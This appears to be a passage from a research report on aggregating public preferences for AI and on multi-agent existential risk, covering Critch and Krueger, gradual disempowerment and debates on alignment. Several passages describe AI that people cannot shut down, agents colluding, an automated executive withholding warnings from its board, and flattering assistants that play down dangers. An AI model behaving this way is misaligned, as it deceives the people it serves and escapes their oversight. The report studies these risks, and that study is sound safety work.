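In the best-known trial by an AI company, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write a constitution for an AI model. In constitutional AI, a model judges and revises responses according to such a list of principles, which replaces much of the human feedback. Anthropic had written the original list itself.

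Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Anthropic's announcement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the results into principles, trained a model on them and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

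The votes revealed two opinion groups that agreed on most statements, and the team left out statements that divided them. Polis can look for common ground by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64. A statement with 100% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50, even if the first group is so large that 95% of all participants agree with the statement.

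About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow individual principles, so it is hard to know how much the public's particular choices mattered.

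In a related consultation in 2025, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible responses to prompts on which people tend to disagree. It then compared their views with the written rules for its models, as *Collective alignment* describes.

### Statements that represent or unite a group

Ordinary voting needs a list of options, but the best statement of a group's views may be one that nobody has written yet. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used a language model to write new statements and predict how much each person would agree with them, aiming for a short list that represents a range of opinions.

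Suppose the method must choose five statements for 100 people. It looks for a statement and a group of 20 people for which the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, then repeats the search with everyone else. If the language model's answers are accurate, there is no omitted statement that 20 people would all rate above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. A minority of 20% with a shared view can therefore secure a statement of its own.

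In a test about how far chatbots should personalise their answers, 93 of 100 participants said the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the guarantees to language models that make small mistakes, and applied the method to opinions about improving a city and to reviews of drugs. These tests suggest the method works on other subjects, though summarising existing opinions is easier than getting people to act on a summary.

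The Habermas Machine, which supplied the real voting data in the previous section, looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The process had four steps:

1. People in a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
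2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The Schulze rule combined the predicted rankings and chose a statement, which members then criticised.
4. The system wrote revised statements using the criticisms, and members ranked them.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the revised statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. A separate trial with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results.

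A preference rate of 56% is modest, but software that matches human mediators could still be valuable because it can work with many groups at once. It is less clear whether the agreement lasts. People may endorse a vague statement that leaves the hard part of a dispute unresolved, just as the Borda rule can favour a bland answer. The Schulze rule also doesn't guarantee protection against near-copies, which a language model could easily produce when asked for several drafts.

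### Learning the rule itself

In these trials, people designed the voting rule and AI supplied the statements. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead used reinforcement learning to design a rule and had people vote on it.

Four players started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before the players divided it. The researchers considered three familiar ways to divide the fund. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount, a libertarian rule pays players in proportion to what they put in, and a liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their starting money they put in. If a player with 10 coins contributes 5 and a player with 2 contributes both, the richer player gets 2.5 times as much as the poorer one under the libertarian rule, but half as much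 under the liberal egalitarian rule.

The researchers first trained simulated players to behave and vote like people. A learning agent then searched for the division rule that would win the most of their votes. Its rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their starting money. When real people played under this rule and each of the three alternatives, a majority preferred the AI's rule in every comparison.

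This combines the report's two fields, because a learning agent shaped the behaviour of several self-interested players and a vote defined its goal. It also shares a problem with majority voting, since an agent that learns to win votes might find a rule that benefits 51% of people at the expense of the rest. The players also had much smaller stakes and much simpler choices than people have under a real tax system.

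An and Du place such work in a wider field called differentiable social choice, which trains neural networks to act as voting rules, auctions or other ways of making group decisions. In a learned auction, for example, one network allocates the items and another sets the prices. Training rewards revenue and penalises "regret", the most a bidder could gain by lying instead of telling the truth. If a bidder would gain 2 points by telling the truth and at most 3 by naming a lower value, the regret is 1.

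Training neural networks to run auctions has reproduced the best known designs for selling one item and outperformed standard designs for selling several. However, bidders may still be able to profit by lying about what they would pay. Training has to search for each bidder's most profitable lie, and a poor search can miss it, so lying may appear unprofitable when it isn't. Researchers can rule out profitable lies by restricting the network's structure, but this also rules out some good auctions. Proving that a trained network leaves no profitable lies has worked only in limited settings.

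### Strategic answers and missing people

People have more reason to lie when they know their answers will shape a widely used system. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but a 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what the third person wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help. The median works because ratings fall on a single scale, and choosing among many different responses has no equally simple solution.

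Kim and colleagues limit the damage by capping a group's chance of getting its favourite answer chosen according to the group's size. Under their strictest standard, a group with 10% of the population can never get its favourite chosen more than 10% of the time, whatever it reports. The cap offers little protection if one person can open many accounts, a particular risk for online consultations.

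Even when people answer honestly, they may not represent everyone affected. The Anthropic trial asked only Americans and the Habermas Machine trials only people in Britain, although people all over the world use language models. Small children and animals can't take part at all, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others could represent them. Simulated voters could fill some gaps cheaply, but a model's predictions are likely to be worst for the groups missing from its training data.

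### Should everything be put to a vote?

Some people object to aggregating preferences even when it works well. A chatbot shouldn't reveal a stranger's medical records, for example, even if 60% of people want it to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes how well the public constitution performed but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both opinion groups reduces this danger but doesn't help people who are a minority in both.

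Preferences over outcomes also leave out part of what people value. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, point out that people also care how a decision is made. Someone might accept or reject a result based on whether the vote was fair, even when that goes against the outcome they wanted. People can't express this by ranking responses, so Abramowitz and Mattei propose letting them formally state such principles, which would then be used to make and judge decisions.

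A developer could protect rights by removing some options before any vote, but someone has to decide which ones. Leaving that decision to the developer would give the public no say over the most important limits, while a public vote could let a majority weaken them. Democratic constitutions often address this by requiring a much larger majority to change basic rights than to pass ordinary laws. The trials described here did not test such an arrangement for AI.

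## How is this research meant to reduce catastrophic risk, and has it?

Researchers hope to reduce catastrophic risk mainly by showing that demands for safer AI are practical, which makes it easier to turn those demands into laws and standards. The research has helped shape what funders pay for, but nobody has shown that it has made a catastrophe less likely.

### How separate projects could add up to a catastrophe

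Critch and Krueger are most concerned about AI that people could not stop. They call an AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. Such a technology wouldn't need human-level intelligence. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and software that consumed the Earth's resources fast enough could do something similar. Critch and Krueger expect a prepotent technology to be fatal unless its makers take great care, because people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can work outside those limits, as they already do under the ocean and on Mars.

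Such a technology might have no single maker. In one of their scenarios, Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one key ability, and Group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it. Group A's system learns of the algorithm, uses it and becomes unstoppable. Neither group built a prepotent system alone, so each could have checked its own work carefully and still missed the danger.

Large numbers of AI systems also leave little room for error. Critch considers an operation that AI systems might perform a million times, such as interacting with another AI system. If each operation has the same independent chance p of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that they all do is p^1,000,000. For that chance to reach even 55%, p must be at least 99.99994%.

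### Showing that a demand can be met

Critch thinks computer scientists can contribute most to existential safety by preparing for governance demands, which are social or political pressures for AI to have or avoid some effect on society. For example, people might demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction.

Critch wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing techniques that could meet them. Lawmakers rarely require something that looks technically impossible, and companies can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic when the necessary technique is ten years of research away. That excuse is harder to maintain once the technique exists, and harder still once another company has adopted it. Critch adds that researchers shouldn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even to help a good cause.

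Suppose a legislature wants a chatbot's answers on political topics to reflect the views of the whole public. The methods in the previous section would weaken a company's objection that this is meaningless because the public disagrees. The company could look for statements that every opinion group supports, or give each group's favourite answer a proportional chance of being chosen.

This mechanism is plausible, but Critch's examples don't establish that it works. He cites Twitter's decision to maintain a civic integrity policy, which he sees as a response to pressure from employees and the public. The example shows that pressure can change a company's policy, but not that a new technique made the difference. One reader asked him for detailed examples of future demands that would take longer to meet without the research.

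In another reply, Daniel Filan doubted that governance demands are reliably good. Established companies can influence regulations to be lenient on them and strict on new competitors, and lawmakers sometimes restrict activities they don't understand. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, GDPR, for giving humanity a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan objected that the law gives power to the European Union, whose interests may differ from those of Europeans, so the details matter. Even so, he expected existential safety to benefit if more people could make demands on AI companies, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and insiders may underestimate the danger of their own technology.

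Critch answered that he valued GDPR for starting a process in which governments limit what companies' systems may do. He agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands. Researchers therefore have to judge which demands are legitimate, which is a political question that their technical training doesn't prepare them to answer.

Koen Holtman questioned whether a lack of techniques is holding back regulation. Holtman had worked for a medical equipment company. Companies in that industry must document every step of development and testing, and regulators audit those records and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could impose the same requirements on companies that build powerful AI without waiting for new research. Holtman therefore gave a lower priority to work on interpretability, fairness and accountability, which Critch rated highly.

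Holtman is probably right about much of company oversight, but an auditor also needs to know what to look for. If nobody can test what thousands of agents from different companies will do together, complete records of tests on each agent won't reveal the danger.

Critch and Krueger also suggest that outside oversight should begin once a group has enough computing power, data and other resources to build prepotent AI, much as some US farming rules begin at a certain land area or level of production. This rule would depend on research, because someone would have to estimate the threshold without building such a system. They propose starting with games, by studying how much faster one agent has to learn than another before it dominates. MARL experiments could measure this, though applying the results to human society would be a very large step.

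### Why Critch scored the two fields so differently

Critch and Krueger declined to rank their research directions and listed possible harmful side effects for each. Critch then scored ten existing research areas by himself and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table gives his scores, out of 10, for six of these areas.

| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
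|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MARL** | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **CSC** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Learning people's preferences** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fairness** | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| **Interpretability** | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **Accountability** | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Helpfulness depends on how Critch expects people to use the results, including people who don't care about existential safety. Educational value is what researchers who do care about it would learn by working in the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed.

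Critch gives MARL only 2 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of machines that interact rapidly and might endanger society. He sees the most promise in getting agents to cooperate when different developers have trained them separately for competing goals. This could prevent destructive conflicts, but it could also help machines cooperate at people's expense. He gives CSC 7 because he expects society to need it to keep AI beneficial and under human control. He rates the two fields almost equally for educational value. MARL shows researchers firsthand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well, and Critch believes that most existential risk from AI comes from people underestimating this complexity.

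The low scores also depend on Critch's assumption that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability mainly brings the release date forward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that companies may weigh reliability against other qualities. If a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, a breakthrough in reliability could lead it to release a safer system, with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of 5 for each. Critch answered that reliability matters so much to companies that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. They were discussing how to keep AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but the same question applies to MARL, because better cooperation might make fleets safer or just make companies deploy them sooner.

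Governance demands may also make research useful in areas that Critch rated low. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected most demands to be for AI with some loosely defined property, such as not deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. To meet such a demand, developers must train a system to have the property and ensure that it still holds in new situations. The first task is close to learning people's preferences, and the second is the reliability research that Christiano and Critch discussed. Critch gave both areas 1 for helpfulness. Shah's argument seriously challenges that ranking, but not the idea that research can help developers meet governance demands.

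MARL and CSC also overlap, a difficulty raised by Sammy Martin, who was studying how learning agents behave when they vote repeatedly. Getting separately trained agents to cooperate often means designing the rules under which they interact, and Critch counts mechanism design as part of CSC. So a project that chooses a voting rule for learning agents could score 2 as MARL or 7 as CSC. The experiments with contracts and mediators described earlier are equally hard to classify. Critch's reasons are therefore more useful for judging a particular project, by asking who will use its results and for what, than for choosing between the two fields.

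### A forecast that ends with algorithms governing algorithms

Critch's high score for CSC rests on a five-step forecast, and each step is open to objection.

1. **Companies sell aligned AI.** Once companies can build very powerful AI that does what its user wants, Critch expects them to sell it. Sales bring in money and information, hoarding would look antisocial, and politicians would prefer companies to share. But Vanessa Kosoy replied that if greater investment brings sharply rising returns, one system could become far more powerful than all the others, and whoever controlled it would have all the power.
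2. **Many people and organisations get it.** Critch acknowledges that he may be wrong about this. Even if he is right, Kosoy warned, companies and governments could use their wealth to gain much more power from AI than ordinary people could.
3. **Society becomes too complicated to follow.** People then find it harder to keep up with important developments and to hold the economy accountable for their wellbeing. Christiano answered that AI systems could also help people understand and influence society.
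4. **Algorithms have to govern other algorithms.** Critch expects events to move too fast for people to monitor. People could agree to slow down instead, as he notes, but he doubts that today's laws and norms could keep such an economy stable. An agreement to slow down would also be a social dilemma, since each company or country might gain by continuing while the others waited.
5. **CSC helps to supply the rules.** Critch considers it the most mature area of computer science for thinking about the structure of society as a whole. He also thinks existing legal norms are much better than the replacements many computer scientists propose, and he cites a 2020 article by Seth Baum for arguments against treating CSC as a complete solution. Christiano doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions.

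A forecast with this many steps can easily be wrong. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be only 33%. CSC could still be useful if the first step failed. Kosoy argued that if one system became dominant, a good future for everyone would require it to be democratic by design or to have very secure controls on who could use it. Deciding how to share control of a single system is the kind of problem CSC studies.

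Critch also thinks leaving these questions to future AI systems is a terrible idea, because people who haven't studied them couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. Another reader suggested that AI able to learn what people would want after careful reflection could help solve many of the other problems, but agreed that people would still need to do some of the work themselves to check its solutions.

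### Sharing control to prevent a race

Critch and Krueger describe another way this research could reduce risk, one that depends less on new laws. If several groups can share control of one powerful AI system, each has less reason to rush to build its own first. Each group can also object to risks that another would accept for its own purposes, such as advancing a political agenda.

The groups would first have to agree on a plan, which is difficult if they have different beliefs. Suppose two institutes each think there is an 80% chance that their own method is better. They could agree to test both methods and give the final say to the institute whose method does better. Each would then expect an 80% chance of getting the final say, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 paper in which Critch and Stuart Russell work out when a plan is Pareto optimal, as judged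 by each party's own beliefs. They warn that people who can work together without settling their disagreements have less reason to find out who is right.

The groups would also have to decide who can shut the system down. If any one of them can, the system may be unreliable. If each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance per year of shutting it down needlessly, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten have to agree, a single group can block an urgently needed shutdown. Critch and Krueger add that a group could misuse its power to shut down a system that society depends on, since threatening a shutdown would give it strong leverage in any negotiation.

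Shutting down many interacting AI systems raises a further problem, because agents that keep running after the others have stopped may become dangerous, even if each was safe as part of the group. Similarly, taking off is normally safe for a pilot but would be extremely dangerous if all the air traffic controllers had stopped work.

Companies would also have to share control without breaking competition law. Adding more groups can slow decisions or leave everyone assuming somebody else is handling a danger. Critch and Krueger therefore don't claim shared control is always safer. They recommend studying both industries that have managed hazardous technology well, such as air traffic control and nuclear power, and industries that have had disasters.

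### What has happened since 2020?

A prevented catastrophe leaves no record, so it is more practical to check whether the earlier stages of Critch's mechanism have occurred. In those stages, researchers would develop a technique, somebody would show that it meets a demand, and a company or government would require it.

For preference aggregation, the first two stages have partly happened. Anthropic's trial of a publicly written constitution and OpenAI's consultation about its models' rules showed that companies can collect people's views and use them to train or assess a model. But both were voluntary, so they don't show that anyone requires companies to do this.

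Multi-agent testing seems to be at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that most safety evaluations test models in isolation, and that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor the sudden changes that can occur when large groups of agents interact. Because this comes from a leading developer, it is good evidence that multi-agent testing had not become normal practice by June 2026.

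In the same announcement, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on the problem. The partners were the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, grants can be as large as $1 million and last one or two years. Researchers had until 8 August 2026 to apply, and the funders planned to choose among the applications in the autumn.

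In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders give particular weight to realistic test environments, because the simple games that researchers have mostly used have important limitations. They want groups of leading models to interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. Researchers would also have to establish when results from these simulations can be trusted outside them. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections would fall well short of these requirements.

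The funders also want to learn how groups of agents fail, to strengthen the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments, and to find ways to oversee and control large groups. One proposal is to use circuit breakers and limit how quickly agents can act, which could stop an event like the 2010 flash crash from getting worse. This would be a modest version of the algorithmic government that Critch forecast.

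His ideas may have had some influence on the call. It lists Critch and Krueger's survey among 13 earlier works that its approach builds on, and the funders agree with Critch and Krueger that making individual models safe and aligned is not enough. However, the funders name three more recent papers as their direct inspiration, so they might well have reached the same view without the survey. The call focuses more on interactions among agents than on CSC. It includes mechanism design, but as a way to influence how agents behave, and none of its four research areas is about turning people's preferences into decisions.

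Schmidt Sciences gives a practical reason to do this research early. Companies are quickly adopting shared protocols for communication between agents, and these tend to be designed with usefulness ahead of security. A protocol becomes hard to replace once many companies rely on it, so the funders prefer to test and strengthen the existing ones. This supports Critch's advice to prepare solutions before there is demand for them, but it also suggests that the best time to do so for these protocols has already passed.

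It is too early to judge Critch's forecasts of neglect for 2030, but they can be compared with progress so far. A straight line between his neglect scores for 2020 and 2030 would put MARL at 1.6 and CSC at 4.4 in 2026. The CSC figure looks reasonable, since most of the fairer training methods still lack large tests. The MARL figure looks too low for the parts of the field that matter most to safety, since Google DeepMind says the complexity of multi-agent systems is outpacing safety research. Critch expected something like this split, predicting that MARL would grow because it is useful for training learning algorithms, but that it probably wouldn't become more concerned with society.

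His main reason for rating MARL low was that it would help companies deploy fleets of agents, but MARL may have contributed little to the fleets companies run today. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that most current multi-agent systems are teams directed by a single person or organisation. The agents in such a team can all work towards their owner's goal, so the developer doesn't need methods for handling conflicts of interest. The agents also don't have to be trained together. Chirra and colleagues found that leading language models can write programs that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners when everyone shares the same reward. A developer could therefore build a large fleet from copies of one language model, using ordinary software to divide up the work.

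If companies can build fleets of agents without MARL, MARL research adds less to the danger than Critch feared. Studies of how agents with different owners behave together would then deserve a score above 2, because companies have less reason to fund them than to fund work on their own fleets. Critch's concern would be stronger again if developers began using rewards to train whole fleets as the agents interact, because advances in MARL would then directly help developers deploy those fleets.

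## If every AI system served its own user, would humanity still be at risk?

Humanity would probably be much safer if every AI system served its own user, but wars and competition that no user wanted could still put it at risk. Researchers disagree about whether people could prevent such disasters with help from those systems. The answer affects how many researchers should work on aligning individual systems rather than on problems that arise among many systems and people.

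### The case for aligning each system

Christiano worries that developers may build AI systems that are much more competent than people and that try to do things nobody wants. He thinks better control over what the systems try to do would directly reduce this risk, so he questioned Critch's claim that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety.

Christiano also expects alignment to help large groups of people through existing institutions. A method for making an AI system serve one person could also make it serve a company or a government, since these already have ways of deciding what they want. Systems that represent different people could deal with one another in markets and democracies. For example, a landlord's AI system and a tenant's could negotiate a lease under today's contract law.

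The remaining work would be to improve laws and other institutions before AI puts more strain on them, and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society, which could include negotiating and drafting agreements. Christiano thinks both are extremely important, but neither looks much like computational social choice to him. He wanted to know why Critch thought other areas mattered so much more than alignment, even before considering how few people worked on them. He wasn't arguing that everyone should work on alignment.

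Sammy Martin answered that nobody can know in advance whether AI systems will need the same institutions as people. Experiments might show that learning agents tend to coordinate in some harmful way that a particular regulation could prevent. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models didn't reward good reputations, so a reputation system that works for people might fail for the models.

### Why serving users may not be enough

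Critch argued that giving everyone a loyal AI system makes everyone more powerful but doesn't automatically make society safer, and might hasten a disaster. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, making each agent more loyal to its own user doesn't stop both from defecting.

Critch wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. Outsiders should be able to see what a system is doing, whether it benefits them and whether it is fair. Suppose a country builds an AI system to plan its defence. If its neighbours can't tell whether the system is also planning an attack, they might rush to deploy their own, even if the first system is purely defensive and completely under its owner's control. He expects this kind of suspicion and competition to increase existential risk by default.

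A very well-aligned system might make itself more transparent because that would be good for its user. Critch would rather build systems to be more transparent from the start than hope for this. He thinks doing so is necessary to reduce existential risk below about 3% or 1%, though he reached these figures by judgement rather than calculation.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch sees externalities, or harms to outsiders, from competition among many AI systems and owners as the most likely source of existential risk. Pollution is the standard example. If a factory pollutes a river, making the factory more obedient to its owner doesn't help people downstream.

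Those people could negotiate with the factory or pass a law against the pollution, and AI could help them do it. Much of the dispute is about whether people would manage this in time when the harm is global and AI systems act quickly.

### Which failures could become catastrophic?

Aligning AI agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out. They describe three kinds of failure:

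- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

They also identify seven factors that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have private information, so they deceive each other or miss good deals |
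| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another get into a dangerous feedback loop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't withdraw a mistaken threat |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has |
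| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or a break-in spreads between agents |

Conflict is the clearest way that existential catastrophe could happen even if every AI system obeyed its user. Countries already have weapons that could kill much of humanity, and their interests diverge. Commitment problems could make a war between them more likely, and feedback loops could escalate it before anyone intervened. Selection pressures could cause a slower disaster if companies or countries that protected people kept losing to those that didn't.

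Miscoordination by itself seems less dangerous, because agents that share a goal have reason to correct their mistakes. It would matter more if copies of one model ran essential infrastructure, since every copy might make the same mistake at once. Emergent agency, in which a group has a goal of its own, is the hardest factor to judge. A dangerous group goal could be catastrophic, but testing each member separately wouldn't reveal it.

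### Extinction with nobody in charge

Critch described a slow disaster of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A RAAP is a process that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to leave.

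Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome in these cases better than the choices of particular companies do. Asking whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulators is therefore more useful than examining each firm in it.

The process in Critch's main story is competition to produce more:

1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
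2. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another because they make deals faster. Together they cover mining, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from companies outside the group.
3. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
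4. People get plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing because they trade in their own digital currencies.
5. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it content.
6. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down.
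7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch varies the details to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so the stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence. Aligning or closing one company wouldn't change the ending, since another would take over its role. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the pressure to compete.

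A faster catastrophe could occur if two countries each use AI to watch for attacks and promise to destroy the other if they detect one. If one system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, the resulting war could kill everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if they believe the alarm and have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, and so would a relationship between the countries that didn't rest on threats of annihilation.

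The first story is weaker evidence against relying on alignment than it may seem. Its companies pursue objectives that came out of training and that nobody fully understands, so they may never have been well aligned. A system that served a company's owners would presumably warn them before they ran out of water and air.

The scenario could still happen if boards chose to take the risk. Suppose a board tells its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because the delays are losing customers. Each later decision looks acceptable on its own, but together they take the company further from what the board wants. Every board might prefer a general slowdown, yet none dares to go first. If the system predicted this result and didn't tell the board, most people would call that misalignment. If it warned the board and the board carried on anyway, the main failure would be people's inability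 to agree on a slowdown.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without dying out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. For example, a state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably satisfied.

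AI could remove institutions' need for people by replacing them as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions. A state that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that benefited from replacing people could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. AI could also give states more power over culture, making it harder for citizens to organise against these changes. None of this would require an AI system to seek power or betray its user.

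*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way of getting it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous. Depending on AI doesn't meet this standard by itself. For example, a city with an automated water supply wouldn't meet it if residents could still change how the system worked.

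Rob Wiblin raised the objection that people would own the AI systems and collect the profits, in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose workers now earn $60 of every $100 of income and owners earn $40. If AI did all the work and received no wages, owners would get the whole $100. People's total income would stay the same, but anyone who owned nothing would have no income.

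Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He expects AI to concentrate economic power among fewer people rather than take it from everyone. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might keep those wages low, or governments could tax them heavily. Davidson finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. In what he calls very rough notes, he guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

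Ownership may protect people less than this suggests, because it depends on a state that enforces property rights, and people can keep formal power after they lose actual control. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is poor evidence that rulers give up control without noticing.

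A concentration of power could also be catastrophic in itself. If a few owners could permanently exclude everyone else from decisions, most people would be in much the same position as if AI had taken control. Davidson agrees that this is a serious danger, and objects mainly to the idea that the owners would lose power too.

### Would people act on a warning?

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that only a few countries and companies are likely to control the most advanced AI. If their systems are aligned, their leaders can get truthful, highly capable advisers who will tell them when they are about to lose control. The leaders would have a strong personal interest in preventing this, and cooperation would be easier to sustain because they would deal with one another repeatedly. A gradual process would also give them more time to respond than a sudden takeover would.

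Even with truthful advice, leaders might fail to agree on who should slow down first or how to share the losses, because they would have to choose between several reasonable deals. According to Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud believes ordinary competition could cause a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI.

People might also stop asking for the truth. Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, companies sell subtly addictive AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Most people prefer these systems and adopt beliefs that justify using them, while a shrinking minority still wants honest advice. Many of these systems would do what their users asked without protecting their interests, and Davidson counts them as misaligned.

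Peaceful economic competition might put little pressure on people to abandon their values, because a group that protects people may lose little by doing so. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share it reinvests, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, the careful group will be about 6,900 times richer. Its wealth relative to theirs will have fallen by only about 31%. In a war, however, even a small advantage could let one side seize everything.

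Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technologies, so he doubts that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to coordinate a response, and opposition wouldn't necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

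### What researchers have observed

Researchers have seen some of the early changes these scenarios describe, but not a society that has lost control. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). This is consistent with both the first step of the production story and a future in which people remain in charge and use better tools.

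*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Some users treated the assistant as an authority figure. Others asked about personal decisions that depended on their values, received a complete script and appeared to follow it word for word. In user feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, but the researchers don't know why.

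The study is about individuals' beliefs and choices, whereas gradual disempowerment is about humanity's influence over its institutions. A person who lets an assistant write a difficult message to a partner can still vote, join a union or switch to another assistant. The evidence would be more worrying if many people relied on the same few systems for political judgements and couldn't easily switch to others.

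Laboratory experiments on social dilemmas support one part of Critch's argument, that agents that faithfully pursue their own rewards often reach outcomes that are worse for all of them. Some of those experiments also support Christiano, because the same selfish language models cooperated much more once they could write enforceable contracts. Neither result shows whether governments or rival companies could create similar rules for the most powerful systems.

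### Where should an extra researcher work?

In her reply to Critch, Vanessa Kosoy distinguished progress on aligning one AI system with one user from progress on aligning all AI systems collectively with society. She expects roughly three possible outcomes if AI becomes very powerful.

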